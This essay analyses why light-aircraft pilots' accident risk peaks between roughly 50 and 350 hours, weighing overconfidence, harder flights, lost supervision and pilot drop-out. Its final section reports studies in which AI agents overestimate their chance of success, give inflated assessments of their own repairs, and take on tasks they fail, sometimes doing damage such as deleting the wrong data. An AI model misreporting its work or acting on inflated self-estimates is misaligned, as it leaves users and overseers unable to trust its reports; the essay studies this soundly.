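Between 50 and 200 hours, the pilot becomes 40 percent safer on both types of flight, but the overall risk rises by half because a larger share of the flights are of the riskier type. After 200 hours the mix stops changing and the pilot keeps improving, so the overall risk falls. The example produces this peak without assuming that the pilot is overconfident.

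In this example, hard flights are always five times as dangerous as easy ones. If *r* is the risk on easy flights and *h* is the share of hard ones, the overall risk is *r* × (1 + 4*h*). Raising *h* from 5 to 50 percent multiplies the overall risk by 2.5, so the pilot would have to cut the risk of every flight, easy or hard, by 60 percent to keep the overall risk the same.

The timing of the shift matters as much as its size. If hard flights made up only 15 percent of flying time at 200 hours, the overall risk at that point would be 0.96, and it would fall continuously from 50 hours to 1,000. A killing zone appears only if the shift toward hard flights is quick at first and then levels off.

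An instructor lowers a student's average risk by canceling the most dangerous flights. This protection ends when the student passes the test, at around 65 hours. If losing it were the whole explanation, risk would probably jump soon after the test and then decline with practice. A peak at 200 hours fits better with a gradual change in the kinds of flights pilots make.

### Comparing students with private pilots

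Craig believes that instructors' oversight makes a large difference. He counted 661 accidents among students flying solo from 2012 to 2021, when there were an average of 160,797 active student pilots, or one accident for every 243 students. For private pilots he gets one for every 46. He calls this result backward, since private pilots have more experience and have passed a test.

These figures compare ten years of accidents with the number of pilots in an average year, so they aren't yearly risks. The yearly figures would be about one accident for every 2,430 students and one for every 460 private pilots. The mismatch affects both groups equally, so private pilots still have about five times as many accidents per pilot as students. The true rate for private pilots must be higher, because the accident count leaves out those with more than 1,000 hours while the pilot count includes them.

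Differences in hours flown are a bigger problem and could erase the gap. The student count covers only solo accidents, and students do much of their flying with an instructor aboard. Student certificates also no longer expire, so the 160,797 may include people who have given up. Private pilots without an instrument rating averaged 67 hours a year in Knecht's sample. If private pilots in general fly that much, students averaging about 13 solo hours a year would have the same accident rate per hour. The whole private course requires only 10 solo hours, so the real average could easily be lower than 13, which would give students the higher rate.

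Ison gives similar figures for 2010, with the same weakness. Students held 20 percent of pilot certificates and had 5.7 percent of accidents, while private pilots held 30.8 percent and had 49.1 percent. A 1967 report by Veregge, listed in the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, also found that students generally had a better accident record in 1964 than holders of other certificates.

Craig's figures on how often accidents are fatal are more reliable, because they don't depend on the number of pilots or the hours they flew. Of the students' solo accidents, 6.2 percent were fatal, compared with 14.3 percent for private pilots with up to 1,000 hours. Even if both groups had the same number of accidents per hour, private pilots would have 2.3 times as many fatal ones. But the percentages measure only how severe the accidents were, and a private pilot's accident could be more severe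 because of the flight itself rather than because nobody approved it.

Training as a whole can be roughly compared with personal flying by hours. AOPA's *Flight Training Accident Report* puts training at about 20 percent of flight activity. Walach (2023), in *Safety in Flight Training*, cites a finding by Boyd and Dittmer that training accounts for 14 percent of general aviation accidents. According to Ison, personal flights made up 42 percent of activity and 78 percent of accidents in 2010. These shares imply that personal flying has about 2.7 times as many accidents as training for the same amount of flying. The figures come from different years and may define flying somewhat differently, so the true ratio could be well above or below that.

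The gap in fatal accidents seems to be at least as large. AIN (2024) reports that training had 0.26 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2015–2019, down from 0.49 in 2000–2004. General aviation as a whole had 0.76 in 2017. Training includes lessons for experienced pilots adding new ratings, so none of these rates covers only beginners.

### New Zealand's rates per hour

New Zealand publishes accident rates for lessons, solo training and private flying separately. These are Wackrow's figures for airplanes from 1995 to 2004, with rates per 100,000 hours averaged over the ten years:

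| Type of flying | Accidents | Accident rate | Fatal accidents | Fatal accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with an instructor aboard | 31 | 3.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Solo training | 40 | 7.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Private flying | 195 | 48.3 | 20 | 4.7 |

The accident rate in private flying, where no instructor decides whether the flight goes ahead, is more than six times the rate in solo training. This gap is much larger than the rough American one, and it is calculated from hours flown rather than numbers of pilots.

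The private rate is unreliable, though, because the hours are estimates scaled up from the returns received. Private flying had 22 accidents in both 1995 and 1999, but its rate fell from 107.9 to 42.1. For that to be right, private hours must have grown to more than two and a half times their 1995 level in four years, which is hard to believe. Still, the lowest yearly rate for private flying (25.7) was nearly twice the highest for solo training (13.1), so errors in the estimated hours probably can't explain the whole gap.

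Private flying also includes pilots of every age and experience level, some of whom rarely fly. The table compares types of flying, and a new private pilot's risk could be quite different from the average for private flights.

Wackrow connects the end of supervision to the larger number of accidents he found between 200 and 2,000 hours. He suggests that pilots put themselves at risk when they no longer have an instructor and don't maintain their skills. If most New Zealand pilots stay under supervision until about 200 hours, their risk starts to rise later than in the United States because their supervision ends later. That would be good evidence for this explanation, since a peak tied to experience alone should come at about the same number of hours in both countries. But the range of 200 to 2,000 hours comes only from accident counts. Supervision until 200 hours is also more plausible for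 pilots training for a commercial license than for those who stop at the private one.

### What goes wrong in training

Walach compared NTSB records of training accidents with those of other general aviation accidents from 2013 to 2018. Among the five most common types of accident, abnormal runway contact (such as a hard or bounced landing) made up 30 percent of training accidents and 16 percent of the others. Pilots usually escape serious injury in these accidents. The odds that an accident was a fatal loss of control in flight were about half as high in training as in other general aviation.

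Unintended flight into cloud was the fifth most common cause of fatal accidents outside training, and it played no part in the training accidents. An instructor can stop such a flight before takeoff. But students may also have had few of these accidents because they seldom need to be anywhere and can book another lesson if the weather looks doubtful. A private pilot may have family waiting at the destination.

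Accidents aren't always milder with an instructor aboard. Walach describes a 2017 study by Lee and others in which a fatal training accident was about four times as likely to happen with an instructor aboard as on a solo flight. Part of the reason may be that students fly more hours with an instructor than alone. The type of flying may explain more, because instructors take students into more dangerous exercises than the students would try alone. AOPA's Air Safety Institute found in 2014 that fatal stalls among solo students mostly happened on landing attempts, whereas stalls with an instructor aboard happened most often while maneuvering or practicing emergencies.

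A few students give up both protections before they take any test. Craig found five accidents in which a student was illegally carrying a passenger, and four of them were fatal. One of the fatal accidents happened in Texas in 2018. The student had 192 hours. He ran a horse-training business and regularly flew between training sites, often with passengers. His former instructor hadn't flown with him for several years. He stalled just after takeoff, and he and his passenger died.

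In practice, this student had the freedom of a private pilot, and when he crashed his flight hours were in the middle of Craig's band. But five accidents are too few to show much, and people who ignore this rule probably take other risks too.

### Harder flights and deadlier accidents

Uitdewilligen and de Voogt studied solo student accidents from 2001 to 2005. According to Walach, they found no deaths or serious injuries on first solo flights, but injuries became more severe as students' total hours rose. Accidents while cruising or maneuvering were the most likely to be fatal. Students begin solo flying with circuits of the airfield and later go on longer trips, so the change in the kinds of flights they make could produce this trend while they are still supervised. Students with unusually many hours may also be the ones who struggle to learn, which is how several researchers explain why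 such students have more accidents.

The same thing seems to happen over a whole flying career. Ison reports that O'Hare, Chalmers and Scuffham found in 2006 that 5.1 percent of accidents were fatal when the pilot had fewer than 1,000 hours and 16.7 percent when the pilot had more. The odds that an accident was fatal were 3.72 times as high for the more experienced pilots, but 1.67 times as high after adjustment for other factors. The adjusted ratio would correspond to roughly 8 percent of their accidents being fatal instead of 16.7 percent.

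The study looked at aircraft characteristics and operational factors as well as the pilots, so much of the original gap probably comes from the aircraft the experienced pilots flew and the purpose of their flights. Flight purpose remained important after adjustment, with odds ratios of 7.46 for transport flights and 4.73 for non-agricultural aerial work, compared with other types of flying.

The fatal accident rate could therefore rise with experience even while the overall accident rate falls, as the overall rate did in Golaszewski's figures. Suppose pilots with more than 1,000 hours had half as many accidents per hour as less experienced pilots, but each accident was 3.3 times as likely to be fatal, as in the unadjusted figures. Their fatal accident rate would be about 60 percent higher.

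The 2006 study is decent evidence that more experienced pilots fly in more dangerous ways, but it doesn't show when the change happens. Its dividing line of 1,000 hours puts the whole killing zone in one group, and its data include professional flights. No one seems to have published the share of night flights, long trips or bad-weather flights for private pilots in narrow bands of total hours. So nobody knows how realistic the invented example is, in which the share of hard flights jumps from 5 to 50 percent between 50 and 200 hours.

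### Pilots in the same weather

The NTSB looked more carefully at one kind of hard flight, flying in bad weather. About two-thirds of general aviation accidents in instrument weather are fatal, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005). Between August 2003 and April 2004, investigators studied 72 accidents that happened in cloud, poor visibility or marginal visual conditions. For comparison, the study's managers found 135 flights that had passed safely through similar weather within 30 miles and 30 minutes of an accident. These flights were under the same flight rules and in aircraft with the same number and type of engines. Every pilot the managers contacted agreed to an interview.

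The design removes much of the effect of mission mix because every pilot in the study was already flying in bad weather. Total flight hours made no significant difference (p = .788) in a model that also included the pilot's ratings, history and type of flight. The NTSB's test statistics imply that the model sorted hours into four groups, so it could have detected a peak that a straight line would miss. But with only 72 accidents, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

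Having an instrument rating did make a difference (p = .002), and so did the planned length of the flight (p = .049). Longer flights carried more risk, but the comparison was between whole flights, so part of the extra risk may reflect more time in the air.

These results support only part of the explanation. They fit the idea that a peak comes from which flights pilots choose, since there was no peak among pilots who had chosen similar flights. But the invented example also assumes that pilots get safer on hard flights as they gain hours, and the NTSB found no sign of that. If the risk on hard flights stayed at 5.0 while easy flights improved, the overall risk at 1,000 hours would be 2.65 instead of 0.9, and the killing zone would not end. The NTSB also cites a survey by Burian in which pilots with more hours knew no more about weather, after adjusting for certificate level. Private pilots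 may need formal training to get better at this kind of flight.

Continuing supervision might also explain why pilots in the study who had learned to fly after the age of 25 had 3.4 to 4.8 times the accident risk of those who had started younger. The NTSB thought aging was an unlikely cause and suggested that people who start young are more often heading for a flying career. Employers, aircraft owners and customers monitor career pilots, while private pilots are mostly left to maintain their own skills. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure supervision directly. Neither the purpose of the flight (p = .152) nor the pilot's highest certificate (p = .533) was significant in the full model, although both should be related to a flying career.

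### Whether the type of school matters

If supervision taught lasting habits, pilots from more closely regulated schools might have fewer accidents later. In the United States, Part 141 schools teach approved courses under formal FAA authority, while Part 61 instructors work under their own certificates. Knecht and Smith compared the two types of school and found no significant effect on later serious or fatal accidents (p > .70). Graduates of both can fly without an instructor's approval from the day they pass the test, so this result fits the idea that supervision protects pilots only while it lasts.

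In the raw counts, about 3.0 percent of the Part 61 pilots in the sample had an accident, compared with 1.7 percent of the Part 141 pilots. The gap was similar among pilots with and without an instrument rating. The gap disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for the risk expected at each pilot's total hours. But Knecht and Smith added up this expected risk over all the pilots in a group, so the adjustment partly reflects the size of the group, and it is hard to know what else it removed.

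The results for examiners raise the same doubt. In the model, pilots tested by FAA inspectors had significantly fewer accidents than pilots tested by designated examiners, who do most of the testing. In the raw counts, the inspectors' group had a slightly higher accident rate, 3.1 percent against 2.9. Knecht and Smith gave the result little weight because inspectors had tested only 22 of the pilots who had accidents. Their study found no reliable difference between schools or examiners, but this is weak evidence that there is none.

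### Whether choosing harder flights is a kind of overconfidence

Someone who favors the confidence explanation could accept all of this and still argue that overconfidence is the underlying cause of the accidents, because it leads pilots to choose harder flights. Nobody makes a pilot with 150 hours take friends over the mountains at night, and those who do have presumably decided that they are ready.

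Overconfidence surely leads some pilots to choose harder flights, but many people learn to fly so they can travel, and they would make longer trips after the test even if they judged their ability perfectly. A pilot can know that a night flight is several times as dangerous as a day flight and still think it worth making. Choosing a hard flight shows overconfidence only if the pilot underestimates the risk.

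Even excellent data on accident rates can't show whether pilots had a realistic idea of the danger when they chose their flights. Suppose researchers had accident rates per hour for each type of flight, in narrow bands of pilots' total hours. If the peak disappeared within every type, that would show only that the choice of flights produced it.

To find out, researchers would need to extend the prediction test from flight checks to real trips. Before each trip, a pilot could estimate the chance of having to divert, of entering cloud by accident, or of landing with less fuel than planned. Unlike fatal accidents, these events happen often enough to compare with the estimates. If overconfidence causes the peak, the estimates should be most optimistic at a few hundred hours, even among pilots on similar flights. If harder flights are enough to explain the peak, the estimates should be about as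 accurate at 200 hours as at 70, but the share of hard flights should be higher.

Much of the information about flights may already exist. Many light aircraft broadcast their position, and researchers could combine those tracks with weather records and electronic logbooks to see how far, how late and in what weather pilots fly at each level of experience. Persuading enough pilots to share their logbooks would be harder, and the sample could be skewed because careful pilots might be the most willing.

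Researchers would need an experiment to separate the effect of the instructor's veto from the effect of harder flights. They could randomly require half of a group of new private pilots to get an instructor's approval for every trip during their first 100 hours after the test, while the other half flew as they do now. Pilots who needed approval would have to be free to plan the same trips as the others, so that researchers could see which trips the instructors stopped. Even with 1,000 pilots in each half, a rate of 1.8 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours would mean only about two per half, so the trial would have to measure close calls instead of deaths.

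## Why risk falls later: learning, recent practice and who keeps flying

Overconfidence and harder flights could explain why risk rises after the practical test. To explain the later fall, both accounts assume that pilots improve with experience, which may not be true. The evidence is better for the fall than for the rise. Among holders of third-class medical certificates, pilots with more than 500 total hours who kept flying had 6.4 accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with 13.4 for everyone else.

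Risk may fall later because pilots gain judgment and skill over the years and keep them. Recent practice is another possible reason, since pilots with high totals mostly got them by flying often and so are less rusty. A third is selection, in which the group becomes safer without any individual doing so, because dangerous pilots leave or professionals make up more of it. If selection explains the entire fall, the risk for a particular pilot with 150 hours may never drop.

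### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that nine pilots in ten have 1 fatal accident per 100,000 hours, which is roughly the real rate, and that the remaining tenth have 5. Over 1,000 hours, accidents kill about 1 percent of the safer pilots and 5 percent of the risky ones. If *q* is the risky pilots' share of the group, the average rate is 1 + 4*q* per 100,000 hours. The table shows how this average changes when pilots leave for various reasons.

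| Who leaves | Risky pilots' share afterwards | Average fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 1.40 | none |
| Pilots killed over 1,000 hours | 9.6% | 1.39 | down 1% |
| Pilots who have any accident over 1,000 hours | 7.9% | 1.32 | down 6% |
| 60% of risky pilots and 20% of the others | 5.3% | 1.21 | down 14% |
| All the risky pilots | 0% | 1.00 | down 29% |
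| 20% of risky pilots and 60% of the others | 18.2% | 1.73 | up 23% |

Deaths can't explain the fall, because even the risky pilots usually survive 1,000 hours. It makes only a modest difference if every accident, fatal or not, ends a flying career. (That row uses New Zealand's average of 8.9 accidents per 100,000 hours and keeps the risky pilots at five times the others' rate.)

Quitting can lower the average risk more, but only if risky pilots are much more likely to quit. Halving the average risk this way takes extreme assumptions. It would happen, for example, if a fifth of pilots started with ten times the others' risk and 85 percent of them quit, compared with only 20 percent of the others. Quitting can also raise the average risk, as in the last row. After a fright in bad weather, a careful pilot may sell the airplane while a bolder one keeps flying.

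Professionals can change the average faster because they fly so many hours. Suppose hobby pilots have 12 accidents per 100,000 hours and professionals have 3. If professionals fly 10 percent of the hours in a low-experience band and 60 percent in a high-experience one, the average rate falls from 11.1 to 6.6, or by about 40 percent, even if no pilot's skill improves.

### How many pilots stop flying

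According to Plane & Pilot's *Pilot Training*, AOPA found in 2010 that only about 40 percent of people who get a student certificate go on to get a private one. Those who drop out may include some poor pilots, but they leave too early for this to explain a fall in risk after 350 hours.

The best figure for how many pilots quit later is an old one. *Attrition from active airman status during 1970* (Booze, 1972) found that about 17 percent of active American pilots dropped out each year. Disenchantment and money seemed to be the main reasons, and medical problems contributed little. Pilots without an instrument rating in Knecht's sample flew an average of 67 hours a year. If new private pilots fly that much and quit at the rate Booze found, about 45 percent will reach 350 hours and about 7 percent will reach 1,000. These are rough estimates, because Booze's figure covers pilots of all kinds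 and new private pilots may well quit faster or slower.

Quitting on this scale greatly reduces accident counts at higher hours even if it is unrelated to risk. A pilot flying 67 hours a year takes about eight years to get from 200 hours to 750, and by then only about 22 percent of the original group would be left. In the chart from Craig's first edition, fatal accidents per 50-hour band drop to about 26 percent of their level in the killing zone. Drop-out alone could therefore produce the entire decline, even if every hour were equally dangerous.

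A contributor to *Private pilot dropout hours*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, tried a similar calculation on Craig's chart, working backwards from the accidents to the number of pilots. If risk were constant, only 40 percent of pilots would start from zero hours. Another 40 percent would have to start at 50 hours, and the last 20 percent between 100 and 150. Since all pilots start from zero, the contributor concluded that training is unusually safe and that a riskier period may follow. This is a forum post, not a study, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because drop-out can explain falling accident counts much more easily than rising ones.

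None of these figures shows whether the pilots who quit were the dangerous ones. AOPA, which wanted to win people back, telephoned 300 active pilots and 300 who had stopped, and asked about the greatest challenge to staying in flying. Reasons for quitting are a poor guide to how safely someone flew. If money is the main reason, quitting may be only loosely related to risk, and the 60-against-20 split in the table would overstate the effect of selection.

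Selection also requires lasting differences in risk between pilots. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking*, which covers helicopters and small airplanes, provides some evidence of these. In two of the reviewed studies, pilots who had been through more hazardous events, such as running low on fuel or getting lost, were also more likely to have met deteriorating weather or flown into cloud. But pilots who fly a lot will have more of both, so the link could come partly from how much they fly.

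### Professional pilots in light aircraft

If experience makes people safer, airline pilots should have fewer accidents in light aircraft than private pilots do. Salvatore and colleagues compared accidents on personal flights from 1973 to 1983 among private pilots and professionals holding airline transport certificates, the highest American pilot qualification. The professionals made up 7.5 percent of all pilots and had 96 fatal accidents, 3.5 percent of the total. Private pilots made up 42.5 percent of all pilots and had 2,358 fatal accidents. Per pilot, the professionals had a little under a quarter as many fatal accidents as the private pilots.

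That figure is probably too low. Salvatore and colleagues left out accidents to certificate holders who didn't fly for a living, about a quarter of the group's accidents, but the 7.5 percent seems to include those people. Adding the accidents back in proportion would raise the figure to about 30 percent of the private pilots' rate.

Exposure is a bigger problem. Salvatore and colleagues argued that the professionals flew light aircraft at least as much as private pilots did, because those who had fatal accidents had averaged 32 hours on the type in the previous 90 days, against 20 for private pilots. But these averages cover only pilots who had fatal accidents, so they leave out every airline pilot who didn't fly light aircraft. If only about 30 percent of airline pilots flew them for pleasure, those who did would have had about as many fatal accidents each as private pilots.

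The kinds of accident are more informative. Weather was a factor about five times as often in private pilots' fatal accidents as in the professionals'. Nearly half of the professionals' fatal accidents that investigators blamed on the pilot happened during aerobatics, often too close to the ground, compared with 20.3 percent for private pilots. By the uncorrected numbers, the professionals had about half as many fatal aerobatic accidents per pilot as private pilots, and about an eighth as many other fatal accidents blamed on the pilot. So the professionals seem to have been much better at avoiding the usual kinds of fatal accident, but to have lost some of that advantage by choosing more dangerous flying.

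Those killed in aerobatics had also spent less time in the type of airplane they were flying, an average of 245 hours against 566 for the others. Thousands of hours in airliners may do little to prepare a pilot to fly a low loop in a biplane.

Even a perfectly measured gap in accident rates between airline and private pilots wouldn't show what caused it, because airline pilots have learned more, fly far more often, and have passed tests that others failed.

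### Pilots who fly for a living

*Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2003) avoided some of these problems by following 3,306 commuter airline and air taxi pilots, aged 45 to 54 at the start, from 1987 to 1997. They flew 12.9 million hours and had 66 crashes. After adjustment for age, pilots who began the study with 5,000 to 9,999 hours had a 57 percent lower crash risk than those who began with fewer (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 79 percent lower). There was no further benefit above 10,000 hours.

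This difference may reflect learning, or it may reflect other differences between the pilots being compared. A 50-year-old with 4,000 hours may have started late, changed careers or struggled to get hired, and any of these could be associated with higher risk. The pilots flew about 3,900 hours each during the study, and their crash risk stayed fairly stable from their late forties to their late fifties. If the extra hours were still making individuals safer, one might expect their risk to have fallen. But aging could have canceled the benefit of experience, and 66 crashes are too few to tell.

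Li and colleagues suspected a "healthy worker effect", meaning that medical standards had already removed pilots whose health was failing. In *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Accidents*, Li, Grabowski and colleagues (2006) extended the idea to a "safe worker effect", which they offered as speculation. Airline pilots are constantly tested for competence, and those who do badly may lose their license or retire early, so the pilots still working at 58 are likely to be the safer ones. This is plausible for airlines, but private pilots have no employer to ground them, so testing should remove far fewer of the less safe ones.

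Helicopter ambulance crews are often cited as evidence that the first years in a job are the dangerous ones. *The Role of Experience* (Werfelman, 2018) describes an Australian analysis of 32 American night accidents between 1995 and 2013. In that analysis, pilots with less than six years in ambulance work were nine times more likely than others to be in a fatal crash in deteriorating weather.

The ninefold figure covers 27 crashes in conditions favoring low cloud or fog, and compares how often they were fatal. (Werfelman also calls all 32 accidents fatal, which would leave nothing to compare.) The figure doesn't show how likely a newcomer was to crash, which would require knowing how many newcomers were flying. The finding that pilots with little ambulance experience had 56 percent of the accidents has the same limitation.

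Experienced pilots crashed in worse weather. The researchers estimated that a pilot with ten years in the job encountered a cloud base about 260 feet lower than a pilot with one year. They may have been able to cope with more, or past successes may have made them overconfident, as the researchers suggest. The study measured years in one kind of work, not total hours, so some of its "inexperienced" pilots could have had long careers elsewhere.

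### Hours on type and recent hours

Total hours may be a stand-in for experience on type and recent flying. Wackrow found that New Zealand's accident pilots most often had fewer than 50 hours on the type they were flying, and that accident numbers mostly fell as hours on type increased. Most of the pilots had also flown little in the previous 90 days, most commonly 1–10 or 11–20 hours. He concluded that pilots who fly less than 40 hours in 90 days are at greater risk.

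These are also counts, not rates. Every pilot goes through the first 50 hours on a type, and those who change airplanes do so several times, but few reach 1,000 hours on any type. A private pilot who flies 67 hours a year averages about 17 in 90 days, so the low bands of recent hours would have many accidents even if recent flying made no difference. Taylor's British study, which had a comparison group, is better evidence that time on type matters. Insurers seem to agree. A summary attached to FLYING's *Safer By The Hour?* says they often give time on type more weight than total hours.

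The FAA's accident rates for 1976 to 1980 provide some evidence on recent flying. Among pilots with up to 1,000 total hours, those who had flown more than 50 hours in the past year had about a third fewer accidents per hour than the rest. Differences in total hours can't explain all of that gap, but pilots who fly often may differ from occasional ones in other ways.

Hollister and others, whose study Childs and colleagues cite, found similar results when they tested the skills of private and commercial pilots without instrument ratings. How often a pilot had flown since qualifying predicted skill best, followed by the logarithm of total hours, and then by years since qualifying. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of hours predicts the same gain in skill, which would fit a long tail like the one in Knecht's curves. But the three factors together explained only about 25 percent of the differences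 between pilots.

Recent practice also matters for experienced pilots. *Irregularity of Flight and Slow-Flight Practice* cites a study of 123,140 airline flights in which the pandemic break in flying clearly affected how often aircraft went outside set limits. It also cites research on military pilots back from Vietnam, whose skills had eroded after eight months in non-flying jobs.

But frequent flying doesn't keep every skill fresh. Childs and colleagues cite an NTSB study of accidents after engine failures in light twin-engine airplanes. Many of the pilots had more than 3,000 hours, but engine failures are rare and few pilots practice handling them.

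Recent practice could account for a good part of the fall in risk as total hours rise, because pilots who fly little rarely reach high totals. A pilot who flies 20 hours a year would take almost 47 years to get from 65 hours to 1,000.

### Separating learning from selection

Following the same pilots would separate changes in people from changes in the group. Take everyone who reaches 200 hours, and let *w* be the share who stop flying before 1,000. Call the average risk of those who will stay *S*, and of those who will leave *L*, with the subscript giving total hours. The fall in the group's average risk between 200 and 1,000 hours is then

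(S₂₀₀ − S₁₀₀₀) + w · (L₂₀₀ − S₂₀₀)

The part in the first brackets is how much the pilots who stayed improved, through learning or better practice, and the rest is the effect of selection. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of risky pilots and 20 percent of the others quit, those who quit make up 24 percent of the group and have a rate of 2.0, compared with 1.21 for those who stay, a difference of 0.79. Selection lowers the average by 0.24 × 0.79, or 0.19, which is the whole fall from 1.40 to 1.21.

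Comparing pilots with different hour totals at a single point in time shows only the overall fall in risk. To separate the effects of learning, recent practice and who keeps flying, researchers studying pilots at 1,000 hours also need to know who was flying at 200 hours and how safely they flew.

Researchers can't use fatal accidents to compare the early risk of pilots who later quit with that of pilots who kept flying, because everyone in both groups survived those early hours. They would have to count non-fatal accidents or close calls. At 13.4 accidents per 100,000 hours, 10,000 new private pilots would have about 400 accidents in their first 300 hours after the test, which is probably enough for the comparison. Comparing the same pilots after busy and quiet months would help separate the effect of recent practice from that of learning.

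Nobody seems to have done this for private pilots. Childs and colleagues followed new private pilots for only two years and measured their skill, not their accidents. Li and colleagues' 2003 study had the right design and ran for long enough, but its pilots were middle-aged professionals.

The tracking method in *Irregularity of Flight and Slow-Flight Practice* may offer a cheaper way. The paper matched FAA registers of aircraft and pilots to find privately owned airplanes, then used a public website to look up their flights. Repeating this every year for a decade and adding accident records would show who flew less, who stopped, and how they had been flying beforehand. It would miss pilots who rent, probably including many in Craig's band.

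## Whether AI agents misjudge their own ability most at middling capability

Testing Craig's explanation requires comparing predicted with actual performance as skill grows, which is much easier to do with AI agents than with pilots. AI agents are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human checking. Researchers can ask an agent how likely it is to succeed at each of several hundred tasks, let it try them all, and compare its predictions with the results. An agent's "confidence" here is just the probability it gives when asked. Craig's explanation doesn't depend on anything peculiar to flying, so agents are a reasonable place to look for the same pattern.

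### What takes the place of flight hours

A pilot's flight hours roughly measure both skill and how long the pilot has had to learn from mistakes. In AI, these two can vary separately, so a study could compare successive models from weak to strong or follow one system through its time in use.

Capability fits Craig's explanation better than time in use does. A pilot with 200 hours has flown all of them, but a new model, which many people start using at once, can be highly capable on the day of its release without having learned from any failures of its own. Time in use matters most within a single session, where an agent can see how its earlier attempts turned out.

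An accident, for an agent, is a failure that does damage, such as deleting the wrong data. The confidence explanation predicts few accidents per task among weak agents, which get stuck before they can do much harm. Accidents should be most common among agents that can start most tasks but can't tell which ones they will fail, and then become rarer as self-knowledge improves. Here is an invented example:

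| Out of 100 tasks | Weak agent | Middling agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent can start | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Tasks it would finish correctly | 5 | 45 | 85 |
| Tasks it would start and fail | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Share of those failures it foresees and avoids | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Failures that happen | 12 | 36 | 6 |

If a fixed share of failures does damage, accidents peak in the middle column. But they would peak there even if the strong agent foresaw only 20 percent of its failures, since it would then have 12. So a peak in accidents wouldn't confirm the confidence explanation. Testing it requires measuring how well agents predict their own failures.

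### A worked example of calibration

Calibration is how closely an agent's estimates of its chance of success match how often it succeeds. Suppose three agents are offered the same 20 tasks. Each would succeed at 10 of them, and each accepts only the tasks where it estimates its chance of success at 60 percent or more.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 90% on every task | 50% on every task | 90% on ten tasks, 10% on the other ten |
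| Average estimate minus true success rate | 40 points | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks taken | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Failures | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Agent C would succeed at nine of the ten tasks it rates highly and at one of the others. Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing tasks because it lacks what researchers call discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The usual measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Agents A and B score 0.5, no better than random guessing, and agent C scores 0.9.

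### Agents that predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software repairs that changed an average of 107 lines of code. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The gap in this table is based on the estimates made after the work.

| Model | True success rate | Estimate after the work | Gap | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after it |
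|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 38 points | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 34 points | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 55 points | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three were badly overconfident and could hardly tell their successes from their failures. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99 percent, leaving almost no room to rate one task as harder than another. Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, perhaps because a plausible-looking repair is reassuring even when it's wrong. With only 100 tasks, though, that difference could be due to chance.

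When the second agent was told to look for bugs, the share of failed repairs that it rated at least 70 percent likely to be correct fell from 72 to 45 percent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, so the model became less confident but no better at spotting failures.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts, each worth $1 for success and minus $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model had a 50 percent chance of being able to solve each one. The model could see the results of its earlier contracts. They ran the series 512 times for each model.

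Every model stayed overconfident even after failing about half the contracts it accepted, but some became more careful. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models that did better gained mostly by turning down more work, since their ability to tell which contracts they could complete improved only slightly.

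The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates. They took bad contracts because those estimates were too high. This is good support for the premise that overconfidence leads to taking on tasks one can't handle, a premise that is much harder to test on pilots.

Barkan and colleagues also ran ten models on 499 longer software tasks and asked for an estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Kaddour and colleagues found instead that estimates for GPT and Claude usually dropped partway through. They had a separate agent do the estimating, which may explain the difference. The drop was about as large on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so it did not help predict failure.

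Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models succeed at far more tasks, so the size of these gaps is probably out of date.

### Weak and strong models compared

To find a peak at middling capability, a study has to cover models of different strength. *Blind Spots* (2026), which comes close to what the prediction needs, compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with small ones on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The average estimate was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

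The large model, GLM-5.2, was the least overconfident. But the two small models, whose names suggest they are the same size, differed from each other by more than Tmax-9B differed from GLM-5.2, so size alone does not explain the differences.

In other comparisons, overconfidence falls as capability rises or shows no trend. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models with multiple-choice questions on 37 programming languages. The weaker models consistently overestimated themselves, while the stronger ones were well calibrated or underconfident. When Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, overconfidence fell as capability rose among Claude models but showed no trend among GPT or Llama models.

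None of these studies finds that models misjudge their own ability most at middling capability. Where there is a trend, the weakest models are the most overconfident. This fits the Dunning–Kruger effect but not Craig's explanation.

Misjudgment could still have risen earlier, at lower levels of capability than these studies cover. Even the weaker models in them can start most tasks and give some kind of answer, so they may already be past the stage that corresponds to a student pilot. A study of pilots that began at 200 hours would likewise miss the first half of the killing zone.

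The decline in overconfidence may also be partly arithmetic. If a model estimates an 80 percent chance of success on every task, its overconfidence is 80 minus its true success rate, so it falls by a point for every point the success rate rises. The model would look better calibrated even though its estimates hadn't changed.

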